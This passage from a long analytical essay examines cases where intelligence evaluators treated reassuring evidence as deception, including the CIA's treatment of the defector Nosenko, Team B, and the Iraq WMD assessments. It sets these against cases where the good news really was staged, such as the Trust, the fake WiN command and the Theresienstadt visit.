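James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, took both reports as deception. His main adviser was Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected in December 1961. Golitsyn predicted that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him and to protect its agents inside American intelligence. Angleton had reasons to take this seriously, including Philby's flight to Moscow in 1963 and other real Soviet deceptions. If there was a traitor to protect, a false defector would bring an innocent explanation for Popov's arrest.

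Heuer (1987), in *Nosenko*, a study written for the CIA's internal journal, describes how the theory grew to cover about a dozen sources. Its believers called it the master plot, and critics called it the monster plot. Believers assumed that anyone who claimed to know about Soviet intelligence but did not report the deception programme, or the traitor it protected, was part of the deception. Royden (2011), in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, writes that they eventually treated any Soviet source who vouched for Nosenko as another plant. That left Golitsyn, the only KGB defector who denounced Nosenko, as the only one they thought was telling the truth, and it meant that no new Soviet source could count against the theory.

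The CIA confined Nosenko in April 1964 and began a hostile interrogation. The polygraph operator said he had been told beforehand that Nosenko was a plant and that the purpose was to break his story. The interrogators accused Nosenko of lying in every answer, though later reviewers of the polygraph charts found no sign of deception on several key questions. Nosenko spent 1,277 days in solitary confinement, according to Goulden (2007). Responsibility for the isolation remains in dispute. Richard Helms, then the head of operations, and John McCone, the CIA's director, approved it. Tennent Bagley, one of the officers who had first questioned Nosenko, later wrote that Angleton had opposed it.

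Nosenko never confessed to working for the KGB against the Americans. He admitted to some lies, for example about his rank, but his interrogators treated the admissions as attempts to cover up holes in his story. They also held the agency's mistakes against him. In 1962 he had described an American sergeant as a code machine repairman, but the agency mistranslated this as a garage mechanic. When Nosenko corrected the error in 1964, the interrogators criticised him for changing his story.

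Some of Nosenko's contradictions were better evidence for him than against him. The interrogators found it suspicious that he gave three different dates for joining the KGB, but a service that had prepared a false defector would surely have made him memorise that date. Nosenko had in fact been hiding a failed examination in Marxism-Leninism, which had delayed his graduation by a year.

The damage extended well beyond one prisoner. A joint hunt with the FBI began with five people whom Golitsyn had named as Soviet agents. The FBI accepted the case against only one of them, a former contract agent who had stopped working for the CIA years earlier. Other careers were permanently damaged, and Congress later compensated some of the victims or their families. Even David Murphy, the head of the Soviet division, came under suspicion, although he believed in the plot himself. Officers from the period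 told Royden's sources that the theory had paralysed operations against the Soviet Union.

The CIA's *The Monster Plot* (1976), an internal review led by the retired officer John Hart, reports that a diagnosis from early 1962 described Golitsyn as a "paranoid personality". His handlers treated this as a threat to the interviews and did not ask whether it affected the value of his theories. According to the review, Angleton's staff had no Russian speaker available for either defector's case. A later chapter found that officers had distrusted information they could have confirmed, because it came from a supposedly tainted source.

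#### The six reviews and Heuer's five criteria

The CIA studied Nosenko's case at length six times between 1967 and 1981. The first two studies, both from the Soviet division, judged him a plant. The other four found in his favour, beginning with one in 1968 by the security officer Bruce Solie, who had questioned him in a friendly way for nine months. In 1969 three officers from the Soviet division, now under new leadership, reviewed every anomaly that any of them considered important. They voted two to one for Nosenko, and the dissenter, who had been one of the theory's main advocates, became much less sure of it.

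Heuer had access to all six studies and asked why capable people had disagreed for so long. He found that they were using five different criteria for detecting deception.

| Criterion | What the analyst examines | Result in Nosenko's case |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Whether the adversary had a reason, the means and an opportunity to deceive | Suggested a plant who was protecting a traitor in the CIA |
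| Anomalies and inconsistencies | Gaps, contradictions and departures from what seems normal | Suggested a plant; the first study listed hundreds in 835 pages |
| Litmus test | Whether the account agrees with a source the analyst already trusts | Suggested a plant, because the trusted source was Golitsyn |
| Cost accounting | What the adversary would lose by giving the information away | Suggested a genuine defector |
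| Predictive test | Whether predictions from the deception theory come true | Nobody applied it explicitly, but important predictions failed |

The first criterion shows only that deception was possible. The second is weak when an honest source would produce anomalies too. A nervous defector with a bad translator and an embarrassing past will contradict himself, so the likelihood ratio of each contradiction may be close to 1. Hundreds of contradictions may also share the same few causes. The reliability of the third criterion depends on the trusted source.

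Weighing what the KGB lost through Nosenko correctly indicated that he was a genuine defector, because a false defector has to hand over something real. Nosenko supplied information on about 2,000 KGB officers. He also told the Americans which offices in their Moscow embassy contained microphones, and searchers who tore out the walls found 52 of them, 47 still working. Bagley argued that the KGB had lost nothing, since Golitsyn had already reported microphones in the embassy. But Golitsyn had said only that the building was bugged, and the State Department had not thought that enough to justify tearing out walls.

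Believers in the plot sometimes made this test impossible to pass. If Nosenko reported an operation that another defector had already revealed, he got no credit, because the KGB knew it had lost that secret. If he reported a new one, they doubted it because nobody could confirm it. As he supplied more valuable information, some concluded that the KGB must be protecting an even more important traitor. Judging a source by what the KGB gave up has this weakness, because believers can always suppose a goal important enough to justify the loss. Nor does a lack of valuable secrets show that a source is false, since an honest source may not have any to offer.

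The master plot implied that investigators would find a highly placed traitor, that Nosenko would probably break under interrogation, and that his leads would prove worthless. Investigators found no such traitor, Nosenko did not break, and a significant number of his leads exposed valuable KGB agents. If believers in the plot had written these predictions down as tests, the failures would have been harder to explain away.

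Heuer had believed the theory from 1965, but he changed his mind as its predictions failed and the valuable information piled up. He still thought the agency would have been irresponsible not to consider the theory, given what it knew in the early 1960s. In his view, the mistake was to treat the theory as fact and stop questioning it.

#### Bagley's continued case

Bagley never accepted the verdict. In 1981 he sent the CIA's new director a study arguing that Nosenko was a plant and that the agency's acceptance of him pointed to continuing Soviet penetration. The director ordered the sixth review, which rejected the argument point by point. In 2007 Bagley made his case publicly in the book *Spy Wars*. His evidence included Nosenko's failure to describe basic features of KGB headquarters, such as its entrances and lifts. Goulden, who reviewed the book, found it convincing when read alone but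 noted that Hart had reached the opposite conclusion.

These gaps are real, and a few may never be fully explained. But Bagley's theory must also explain why a steady flow of KGB defectors and agents over the following decades reported no deception on this scale and no traitor of the kind he feared. It can be true only if they too were plants or knew nothing of the deception, which would mean that most of the KGB was unknowingly serving as cover for a smaller, truly secret service.

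Nosenko could be genuine and still be wrong about some things. He exaggerated his importance and knowledge, so his certainty that the KGB had no contact with Oswald deserves less weight than he gave it. The agency may also have overcorrected for its earlier suspicion. According to an introduction to a reprint of Heuer's article, the rejection of Angleton's views contributed to years of reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was working for Moscow.

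### Team B and the undetected detector

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed panels of outside experts to analyse the same intelligence on the Soviet Union as the agency's own staff. The best known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet strategic objectives under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. One passage of its report concerned non-acoustic detection of submarines. Navies find submarines mainly by sound, but a non-acoustic system would detect other traces, such as a disturbance in the water. A system that worked well could have exposed the American missile submarines, the part of the nuclear force hardest for an enemy to destroy.

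American intelligence had evidence of extensive Soviet research on such methods but had not seen a working system in service. Team B found the absence of one hard to understand, given how much the Soviet Union had spent. It suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed some systems without the Americans noticing.

Team B's wording was cautious, and its starting point was reasonable. Heavy spending does make a working system more likely, and a navy that had one would try to hide it. But the spending should already have raised the estimated probability that a system existed before anyone looked for it. Failing to find one should then have lowered that estimate, at least a little, because intelligence services sometimes do detect new equipment. The absence that surprised Team B also had a more ordinary explanation, that the problem was very difficult and the research had not succeeded.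 Such programmes typically spend money for years without producing a working system.

The report as a whole argued that the CIA had underestimated Soviet ambitions. Its conclusions soon reached the press and strengthened the opponents of arms control. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise, later concluded that most of its specific claims about Soviet weapons were wrong. Some Soviet attack submarines, however, did carry sensors designed to detect another vessel's wake, so the suspicion that non-acoustic equipment existed was not absurd. No evidence has emerged that such equipment put American missile submarines at serious risk.

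### What the cases share and where they differ

In every case the evaluators' suspicion came from something other than the good news. Warren relied on his maps and the example of Pearl Harbor, Moscow on its certainty about British spies, Angleton on Golitsyn, Dulles on his settled opinion of the Soviet leadership, and Team B on the research budget. The good news could at most show what kind of deception to expect if there was any, but the evaluators treated it as further evidence of deception. None of them appears to have decided beforehand what report would have reassured them.

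The errors differed in kind. Moscow's conclusion about Philby followed from its premises, and its main error was a false premise about Britain. DeWitt and the believers in the master plot treated opposite results as support for the same conclusion, which makes theirs the clearest examples of a self-sealing belief. Team B raised only a possibility. Dulles is the hardest to judge because he was assessing intentions, which nobody could search for as investigators searched for a traitor or a microphone.

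The cases also differ in whether the evaluators used the source's information while they still doubted him. Moscow suspected Cairncross but used his information about German tanks anyway. The CIA largely ignored what Nosenko knew about the KGB until late 1967, more than three years after he defected, when Solie began to ask him about it.

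## Why did finding no weapons in Iraq not count as evidence that there were none?

American analysts had a much better reason to distrust good news from Iraq than Angleton had to distrust Nosenko. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme from them before 1991. Twelve years later, United Nations inspectors searched the country for nearly four months and found no sign of a new one. This did not reassure the American government, and in March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also found no biological weapons stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

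### How Iraq earned the suspicion

In November 1990 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. They had also thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to 30,165 litres. These figures appear in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the Robb-Silberman Commission, which President Bush had appointed to explain the intelligence failure.

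The agencies had learned that they could easily miss a large programme in Iraq, so they were right to give little weight to a lack of evidence from satellites and informants. The lesson applied less well to inspectors inside the country. In the early summer of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted to having a large enrichment programme.

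Iraq first tried to hide everything. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of military industry, ordered his staff to move documents and equipment out of the inspectors' reach. When the inspections proved more intrusive than expected, Iraq's leaders panicked and secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, along with the evidence. The CIA reached this view in "Misreading Intentions", an internal review dated January 2006 and obtained by the National Security Archive (2012).

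Because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret, it could not document its disarmament. An inspector would find weapons and records missing whether Iraq had destroyed the weapons or kept them. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of these decisions, so even a well-placed spy might not have learned the truth.

When Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq's leaders feared that he would reveal what they were still hiding, so they handed over large numbers of documents and admitted far more about their past programmes. The CIA's review later concluded that Iraq's statements by the end of that year were mostly accurate, according to an extract in SASS Institute's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012). But to analysts at the time, the new openness "seemed to confirm that Iraq could and would conceal evidence" of forbidden programmes, the reviewers wrote in a passage that Time reproduced.

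The analysts were partly right. The disclosures proved that Iraq had lied for four years, and they were only weak evidence that it had changed, because Iraq would have confessed to whatever Kamel knew whether or not it still had weapons. For the same reason, they were not evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

The disclosures also gave inspectors detailed statements to check. According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the agency had found no sign by October 1997 that Iraq could still produce a significant amount of material for a nuclear weapon. By December 1998 the agency had some questions about the past but no unresolved issues about nuclear disarmament.

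The inspectors left that month, after Iraq had blocked their work. In 1999, American analysts noted that Iraq now had more opportunity for secret research, but said they had no specific evidence of any. In December 2000 they still thought Iraq had taken no major steps to restart its nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged that the agencies had a generally accurate picture of that programme until 2002, though they overestimated Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. The surprise of 1991 had made the agencies wary, but for a decade it did not lead them to claim that Iraq was building a bomb.

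### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and they later obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Experts at the Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear laboratories, thought they were casings for the Nasser 81, an Iraqi artillery rocket. Iraq had told inspectors about its rocket tubes in 1996. Those tubes were made of the same alloy as the new ones and had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness.

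The department published the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket in August 2001. But the CIA drew confidence from the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which thought the tubes' walls were too thick for a rocket. The centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Nasser 81's dimensions. A former inspector writes in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that the Air Force Research Laboratory could have recognised the tubes as suitable for such rockets, but that the CIA consulted only the army centre.

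The CIA also rejected an officer's suggestion to obtain the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied to make the Nasser 81. This would have been a simple check, but in early September 2002 the agency considered it unnecessary because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The CIA and its military counterpart, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), saw support for their view in details that were at least as consistent with rockets.

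| Detail | How the CIA and DIA read it | What they overlooked or dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy | Suggested a nuclear use | Fourteen other countries had used it in rockets, and so had Iraq |
| Strict manufacturing tolerances | Stricter than rockets needed | They were looser than those of Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers often over-specify when copying a design |
| A price of up to $17.50 per tube | High, so the purchase was a priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, even without the strict tolerances |
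| Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets | A cover story | The tubes matched the rocket that Iraq had declared |

The Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made with the tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to produce enough for one bomb a year, while a centrifuge it had built with German help before the Gulf War was four to five times as effective. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that old aluminium designs were the only ones it had managed without much foreign help. This reasonably explained why Iraq might settle for a poor centrifuge, but not why the tubes matched Iraq's rocket exactly.

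The army centre called Iraq's explanation "a poorly disguised cover story". The CIA told senior officials that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the disagreement among American agencies. The Department of Energy's dissent therefore did little to weaken the theory, because the dissent itself could now be seen as the source of Iraq's supposed lie.

Iraq's statement that the parts were for rockets was only weak evidence that they were, since a state buying centrifuge parts might say the same. But the statement could hardly support the centrifuge theory, because that would require a state buying centrifuge parts to say this more often than a state buying rocket parts, which would say it almost every time. The matching dimensions were much stronger evidence for rockets, because Iraq would have had to build worse centrifuges to use rocket dimensions as a disguise. Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who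 had led Iraq's enrichment work before 1991, said after the invasion that such a disguise would not have been very useful anyway, because Iraq had trouble importing any goods.

The true explanation still left some of Iraq's behaviour puzzling. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality, locally made tubes for its rockets just before the war, which raised the question of why it kept trying to buy better ones abroad. The group attributed this largely to bureaucracy. Engineers, afraid of their superiors, had tightened the specifications to look effective without working out why the rockets were inaccurate. As with Nosenko's contradictory dates, an investigator could easily mistake such anomalies in an honest account for signs of deception.

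The Robb-Silberman Commission concluded that analysts had shifted the burden of proof by demanding evidence that Iraq had no weapons. Their centrifuge theory "almost could not be disproved", because they took both confirming and contradictory facts as support for it.

The analysts applied a much lower standard to evidence that Iraq had weapons. Almost all their information about its supposed mobile factories for biological weapons came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to give the Americans direct access to him. The DIA circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. He had made the story up, and the commission found that CIA analysts relied on it too heavily because it agreed with what they already believed.

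In a joint National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002, most of the agencies concluded, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and called the tubes "compelling evidence". The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The Department of Energy still thought the tubes were for rockets, but accepted the overall conclusion because of other evidence that the commission considered very thin.

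The agencies had also made little effort to check whether their starting assumption was wrong. *Collection and Analysis on Iraq* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) describes a detailed list of intelligence needs that a CIA centre issued around the time of the estimate. The centre wanted to fill gaps in its knowledge of Iraq's programmes, and did not ask whether information was missing because there were no programmes.

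### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002, after the Security Council had passed resolution 1441, giving Iraq a final chance to comply. The IAEA searched for nuclear activity. UNMOVIC, a separate UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, searched for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles.

The IAEA had made 237 inspections, most without warning, at about 148 locations by 17 March 2003, when the inspectors withdrew because war was approaching. It also tested Iraq's main rivers for radioactive traces and found some from permitted medical use, which confirmed that the method was sensitive. UNMOVIC had made more than 550 inspections by the end of February and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew about them in advance.

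On 7 March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. According to a United Nations (2003) summary of the meeting, they had concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Iraq had supplied design documents, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings, which helped to explain why its engineers had changed the tubes' tolerances. The inspectors also found that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were forgeries.

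Blix's findings were more mixed. UNMOVIC had found no mobile or underground weapons facilities, but it had found some empty chemical munitions and ordered Iraq to destroy missiles that could fly further than the UN allowed. Iraq had still not accounted for many old weapons, and one Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were missing. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," Blix said on 14 February, according to the United Nations text of his briefing, though he did not rule it out. In January he had told the Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament.

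On 15 January 2003, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that the lack of new evidence "could be evidence in and of itself of Iraq's noncooperation" (RFE/RL, 2003). He added that Iraq was skilled at denial and deception, the intelligence term for hiding true information and supplying false information. The next day, inspectors found 12 empty chemical warheads. On 27 January, the president's spokesman, Ari Fleischer, attributed to Blix the fear that the little found so far was the tip of an iceberg (White House, *Excerpts from the Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer, January 27, 2003*).

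The warheads justified more suspicion, because Iraq should have declared them. But if finding them made hidden weapons more likely, finding nothing should have made hidden weapons less likely. VOA's *Rumsfeld* reports that he also argued that inspectors were not there to "discover things" and that Iraq's concealment made discoveries difficult. If so, an unsuccessful search was only weak evidence in Iraq's favour, but it was still not evidence against Iraq.

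Rumsfeld's remark makes more sense as a complaint about Iraq's conduct. He wanted Iraq to show how it had dismantled its weapons, which would have given inspectors something to report. Resolution 1441 demanded active cooperation, which Iraq gave late and grudgingly. But poor cooperation is evidence of hidden weapons only if a disarmed Iraq would have cooperated better.

Secretary of State Colin Powell argued on 7 March 2003 that if Iraq were truly complying, it would be inundating inspectors with information. South Africa had behaved more like this after dismantling its nuclear weapons. But Iraq had destroyed many of its records, and it had other secrets. The CIA's 2006 review listed Iraq's reputation, security and status among the things that a "paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect. The reviewers concluded that analysts had detected real deceptions but misunderstood the reasons for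 them.

Powell also said that the IAEA had been days from clearing Iraq in 1991, shortly before it learned about the nuclear programme. This was a good argument for continuing the inspections, as ElBaradei intended to do, but a poor one for ignoring them, since inspectors had helped to expose the programme that same year.

The inspectors had now examined the main evidence behind the October estimate. The Arms Control Association's *Separating Fact from Bush Administration Fiction About Iraq's Suspected WMD (Again)* argues that their findings gave ample reason to reassess the estimate, because it relied entirely on information gathered before the inspectors returned. But the CIA continued to say that the tubes were for centrifuges. Its analysts eventually accepted that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but by March 2005 the agency had still not published a reassessment.

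### Past deceit, poor analysis or politics?

One explanation is that the analysts drew a reasonable conclusion that happened to be wrong. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who led a small team that studied the failure, partly agrees. In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), he criticises the official investigations for excessive hindsight, but also finds that analysts ignored negative evidence and did not test alternatives. He still thought hidden weapons were the most plausible explanation of Iraq's behaviour at the time, and that better analysis would mainly have made the agencies less certain. The CIA's review similarly noted that once analysts know a party is an effective deceiver, they give that knowledge heavy weight.

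This explains the belief in leftover chemical and biological weapons fairly well. Iraq had made such weapons, lied about them and failed to account for them, and other countries' intelligence services also thought it still had some. But this does not explain the mistake about the tubes, because the Department of Energy's experts knew the same history of deceit, examined the same tubes and reached the right answer.

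The Robb-Silberman Commission blamed poor analysis and a lack of good intelligence. It accepted that hidden weapons were a reasonable hypothesis, but found that analysts had come to treat the hypothesis as a presumption over time. That presumption best explains the mistake about the aluminium tubes, because the relevant facts were available and the CIA declined to collect some of them.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but it relied heavily on the analysts' own denials. These deserve some caution, since few people would admit to bending their conclusions. The commission's report also contains evidence that politics mattered. A Department of Energy analyst denied any pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Politics can influence analysts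 without explicit orders if they already know which conclusion would be unwelcome.

*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a chapter on Iraq's nuclear disarmament, argues that, for political reasons, officials and analysts never seriously considered that the inspections of the 1990s had succeeded. After the Cold War, it says, American governments treated Iraq as the leading "rogue state", partly to justify a large military, and from the mid-1990s they wanted to remove Saddam. The chapter also points out that the commission did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

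The strongest form of this argument is hard to reconcile with the assessments up to December 2000, in which analysts repeatedly said they had no firm evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. But they still expected Iraq to restart the programme when it could, so the chapter may be right that they did not consider the inspections a success.

Kerr and colleagues, all former senior intelligence officers, found that policymakers had mostly deferred to the agencies on weapons because they thought the agencies had special expertise. That makes political pressure less likely to have caused the original error. Politics better explains what happened in 2003, when officials had already publicly committed themselves to the claim that Iraq had weapons and a large army was waiting near its borders.

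### What the inspections showed

Officials should have interpreted the inspection results separately for nuclear weapons and for chemical and biological weapons. To take illustrative numbers, suppose that in October 2002 an official thought there was an 80% chance that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Suppose also that the inspections would miss such a programme 30% of the time, and would always find nothing if there was none. After the inspections found nothing, the official should have lowered that estimate to about 55%.

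The estimate should have fallen further, because much of the original 80% rested on the tubes, which the inspectors had largely explained. If the official had started at 50% without the tubes, the inspections would have lowered the estimate to about 23%. Only an official who was sure that inspectors would miss the programme could reasonably have ignored their findings.

That would have been hard to justify for a large enrichment programme, which needs thousands of machines and may leave traces in the environment. UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* (2003) reports that ElBaradei told the Council in February that intrusive inspections could assess whether a state had a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation. A small research effort would have been easier to miss, and the October estimate was only that Iraq was restoring its ability to enrich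 uranium.

The inspections revealed much less about chemical and biological weapons, because Iraq could have hidden a small stock almost anywhere. If inspectors had an 80% chance of missing such a stock, an official who was 80% sure that one existed before the inspections should still have been about 76% sure afterwards. In March 2003, the evidence therefore suggested that Iraq probably had no active nuclear programme, but it left open whether Iraq had chemical or biological weapons.

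More time for inspections would not have settled every question. Iraq proposed measuring how much anthrax it had destroyed in 1991, but Blix pointed out that the results would be open to interpretation and that inspectors would still need to establish how much Iraq had made. Iraq also claimed to have used some of a powerful explosive in civilian blasting, but the IAEA could not measure how much. Inspectors also could not learn what Saddam planned to do later by searching buildings. The Iraq Survey Group found signs that he remained interested in restarting the nuclear programme once sanctions ended.

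The IAEA expected that after another two to three months of inspections, if Iraq kept cooperating, it could give the Security Council credible assurance that Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme. Some doubt would remain, so the agency planned to keep monitoring Iraq afterwards to deter it from restarting the programme and to look for anything the inspectors had missed.

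## How can warranted suspicion be told from suspicion that nothing could disprove?

Evaluators who distrusted good news were wrong about Nosenko and about Iraq's nuclear programme. In other cases the good news was false, and people who believed it lost agents, money or a chance to expose a crime. Any test for unwarranted suspicion must not also dismiss suspicion in cases like these, where it is correct.

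### When the good news was false

In the early 1920s, Russian exiles who hoped to overthrow the Soviet government heard of a promising resistance organisation inside Russia called the Trust. The Soviet secret police, then called the Cheka, controlled it. Roth (2025), in *The Trust*, dates the plan's start to late 1921 or early 1922. Historians still disagree about whether the Cheka created the organisation or took over an existing one. Royden recounts that most anti-Soviet groups rallied to the Trust and that several Western intelligence services secretly supported it. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Trust Lives*, the operation kept the police informed of the exiles' plans until 1927. It also divided the exiles into those who believed in the Trust and those who urged caution.

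Poland's communist government later ran a similar deception. Freedom and Independence (WiN, from its Polish initials) had been a real underground organisation, but between 1948 and 1952 the security ministry ran a fake WiN command. Three ministry officers shared the codename of its supposed leader, "Kos". Frydrych-Dominiak (2022) writes in *70. rocznica zakończenia operacji „Cezary”* that about 100 officers were taking part by the end. They sent false reports to the West, intercepted Western agents, and collected 17 radio sets, more than a million dollars and several hundred kilograms of gold. The CIA sent them its plan for sabotaging Polish factories and transport hubs if a world war began. In December 1952 the ministry revealed the deception. It arrested about 230 people, and courts sentenced 15 of them to death.

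The Americans had wanted such an organisation to exist. According to *Almost Successful Recipe*, a declassified American study, the outbreak of war in Korea in 1950 made them fear a Soviet attack on Western Europe. They therefore tried to build large underground forces in Eastern Europe, particularly in Poland, to slow the Red Army. Much of their evidence about WiN came from people and radios that the ministry controlled, so receiving more of it should not have made them more confident.

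The Red Cross visit to Theresienstadt shows how much an evaluator can learn from the conditions of an inspection. Theresienstadt was a ghetto in German-occupied Czechoslovakia from which the Nazis deported Jews to Auschwitz. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) negotiated for 22 months before its delegate, Maurice Rossel, could enter on 23 June 1944. *What did he really see?* (Palmieri, 2026), an article on the ICRC's website, reports that the Germans postponed the visit five times.

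The SS used the time before the Red Cross visit to Theresienstadt to have prisoners plant gardens, paint houses and rehearse performances. To make the ghetto less crowded, the SS deported 7,503 people to Auschwitz between 16 and 18 May, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Theresienstadt*. Holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* adds that the organisers checked the route several times and kept disabled prisoners off the streets. According to Goldbaum Tarabini Fracapane's *The Visit of the International Delegation*, they also told Danish prisoners how to behave and threatened to deport anyone who revealed the real conditions.

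Rossel reported that conditions appeared acceptable. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum concludes that the inspectors were fooled, partly because they had expected people starving in the streets, as in the ghettos of occupied Poland. Palmieri thinks Rossel knew the visit was staged. In his report, Rossel repeatedly expressed astonishment and noted that the ghetto had foods unavailable even in Prague. This evidence is indirect. Rossel refused to retract the report when a film director challenged him in 1979.

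Whatever Rossel believed, the visit could rule out only bad conditions that the guards made no effort to hide. The ICRC had good reason to know this beforehand, because the Germans had chosen the date and did not allow the private interviews that the ICRC normally insisted on in prisoner-of-war camps. A suspicious observer could therefore point to specific defects in the inspection and say what would correct them. Even private interviews might have failed, though, because the Germans had threatened the prisoners.

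### The Soviet weapons programme and Soviet disbelief

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing or possessing biological weapons. A few months earlier, its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Britain's draft of the treaty included on-site inspections, but that American and Soviet negotiators removed them. Without inspections, a state that intended to cheat could sign as easily as one that intended to comply, so the signature was very weak evidence of good faith.

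The programme eventually employed 60,000 people, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. In 1979 one of its plants, in Sverdlovsk, released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and KGB officers posing as doctors took falsified death certificates to the victims' families. Ten years later the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain and described the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed, but Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted it in 1992.

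Many people who worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme believed that the Americans had a secret one too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and journalists watched the destruction of the American stocks. Yet *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes interviews in which Soviet weapons scientists recalled the KGB telling them that American work continued. Because the American government laboratories had visibly closed or changed their work, the story was that the research had moved to universities and private companies.

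The Soviet suspicion that the United States still had a secret weapons programme had some basis. The Soviets hid their own programme behind civilian institutions, so its staff knew that concealment was possible. The Americans had also encouraged the suspicion. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed the Soviets false messages saying that the American programme continued in secret. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the messages did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee documents he cites never mention the messages, but those documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they cannot show what the leadership believed in 1971.

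In December 1991 a Soviet delegation inspected the American sites it had asked to see. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes the trip from the point of view of Ken Alibek, then deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. His superior had told him to bring back evidence of American weapons whatever he saw. At a test site in Utah, buildings that resembled Soviet ones alarmed him, but the doors were rusty and there were no animals. Another delegate dismissed the whole trip as "eyewash". Alibek thought the Americans were hiding the evidence better than he had expected, though his doubts were growing.

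At a former weapons plant in Arkansas he found dust on the floor, a notebook from 1973 and scientists doing research relevant to organ transplants. This convinced him that the Americans had stopped. The officers in the group still disagreed, and one of them stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to check that it really was a water tower.

Alibek later concluded that the most senior Soviet officials must have known the truth and kept up the story to give their scientists a sense of urgency. Zilinskas also thinks that the heads of the intelligence services would have known. Alibek wrote his account after defecting to the United States, so he had a reason to present the Americans favourably. If he is right, the scientists sincerely believed a story that the officials who briefed them knew was false, and no evidence from America could have changed that story because the officials already disbelieved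 it.

### Why famous errors do not give an error rate

Counting such cases is a poor way to estimate how often suspicion of good news is wrong, because cases become famous for reasons connected with their outcome. Warren and Angleton are well known partly because their mistakes harmed innocent people. When an evaluator correctly distrusts a report and avoids a trap, there may be nothing to write about.

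Suppose that evaluators distrust favourable results on 1,000 occasions and are wrong on 100 of them. If 10% of the mistakes become famous but only 1% of the correct judgements do, a historian's list of famous cases will contain 10 mistakes and 9 correct judgements. Suspicion will seem wrong more than half the time, although the true rate is 10%. If correct judgements were instead much more likely than mistakes to become famous, the same list could come from a world in which suspicion is nearly always wrong.

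Undiscovered deceptions also distort the record. The world learned about the fake WiN command because the Polish ministry exposed it, and about the Soviet weapons programme largely because scientists defected. If a deception is never discovered, the records will make the deceiver look honest and anyone who suspected it look wrong.

A better estimate would start from a complete list of suspicions recorded before the truth was known. The CIA's Soviet division produced something like this in 1966, when it judged that at least 12 Soviet sources besides Nosenko were plants. An investigator could check how many of those sources were genuine, though the result would cover only one division working from one theory.

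An organisation that learns from only one famous error may make the opposite one. The reaction against Angleton may have had this effect at the CIA, where Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985 and remained free until 1994. This is hard to test, because people in any service may be reluctant to suspect their colleagues, even without such a history. The Soviets executed one of the agents Ames helped to expose, Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer whom Angleton had considered a KGB plant.

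### Beliefs that absorb contrary evidence

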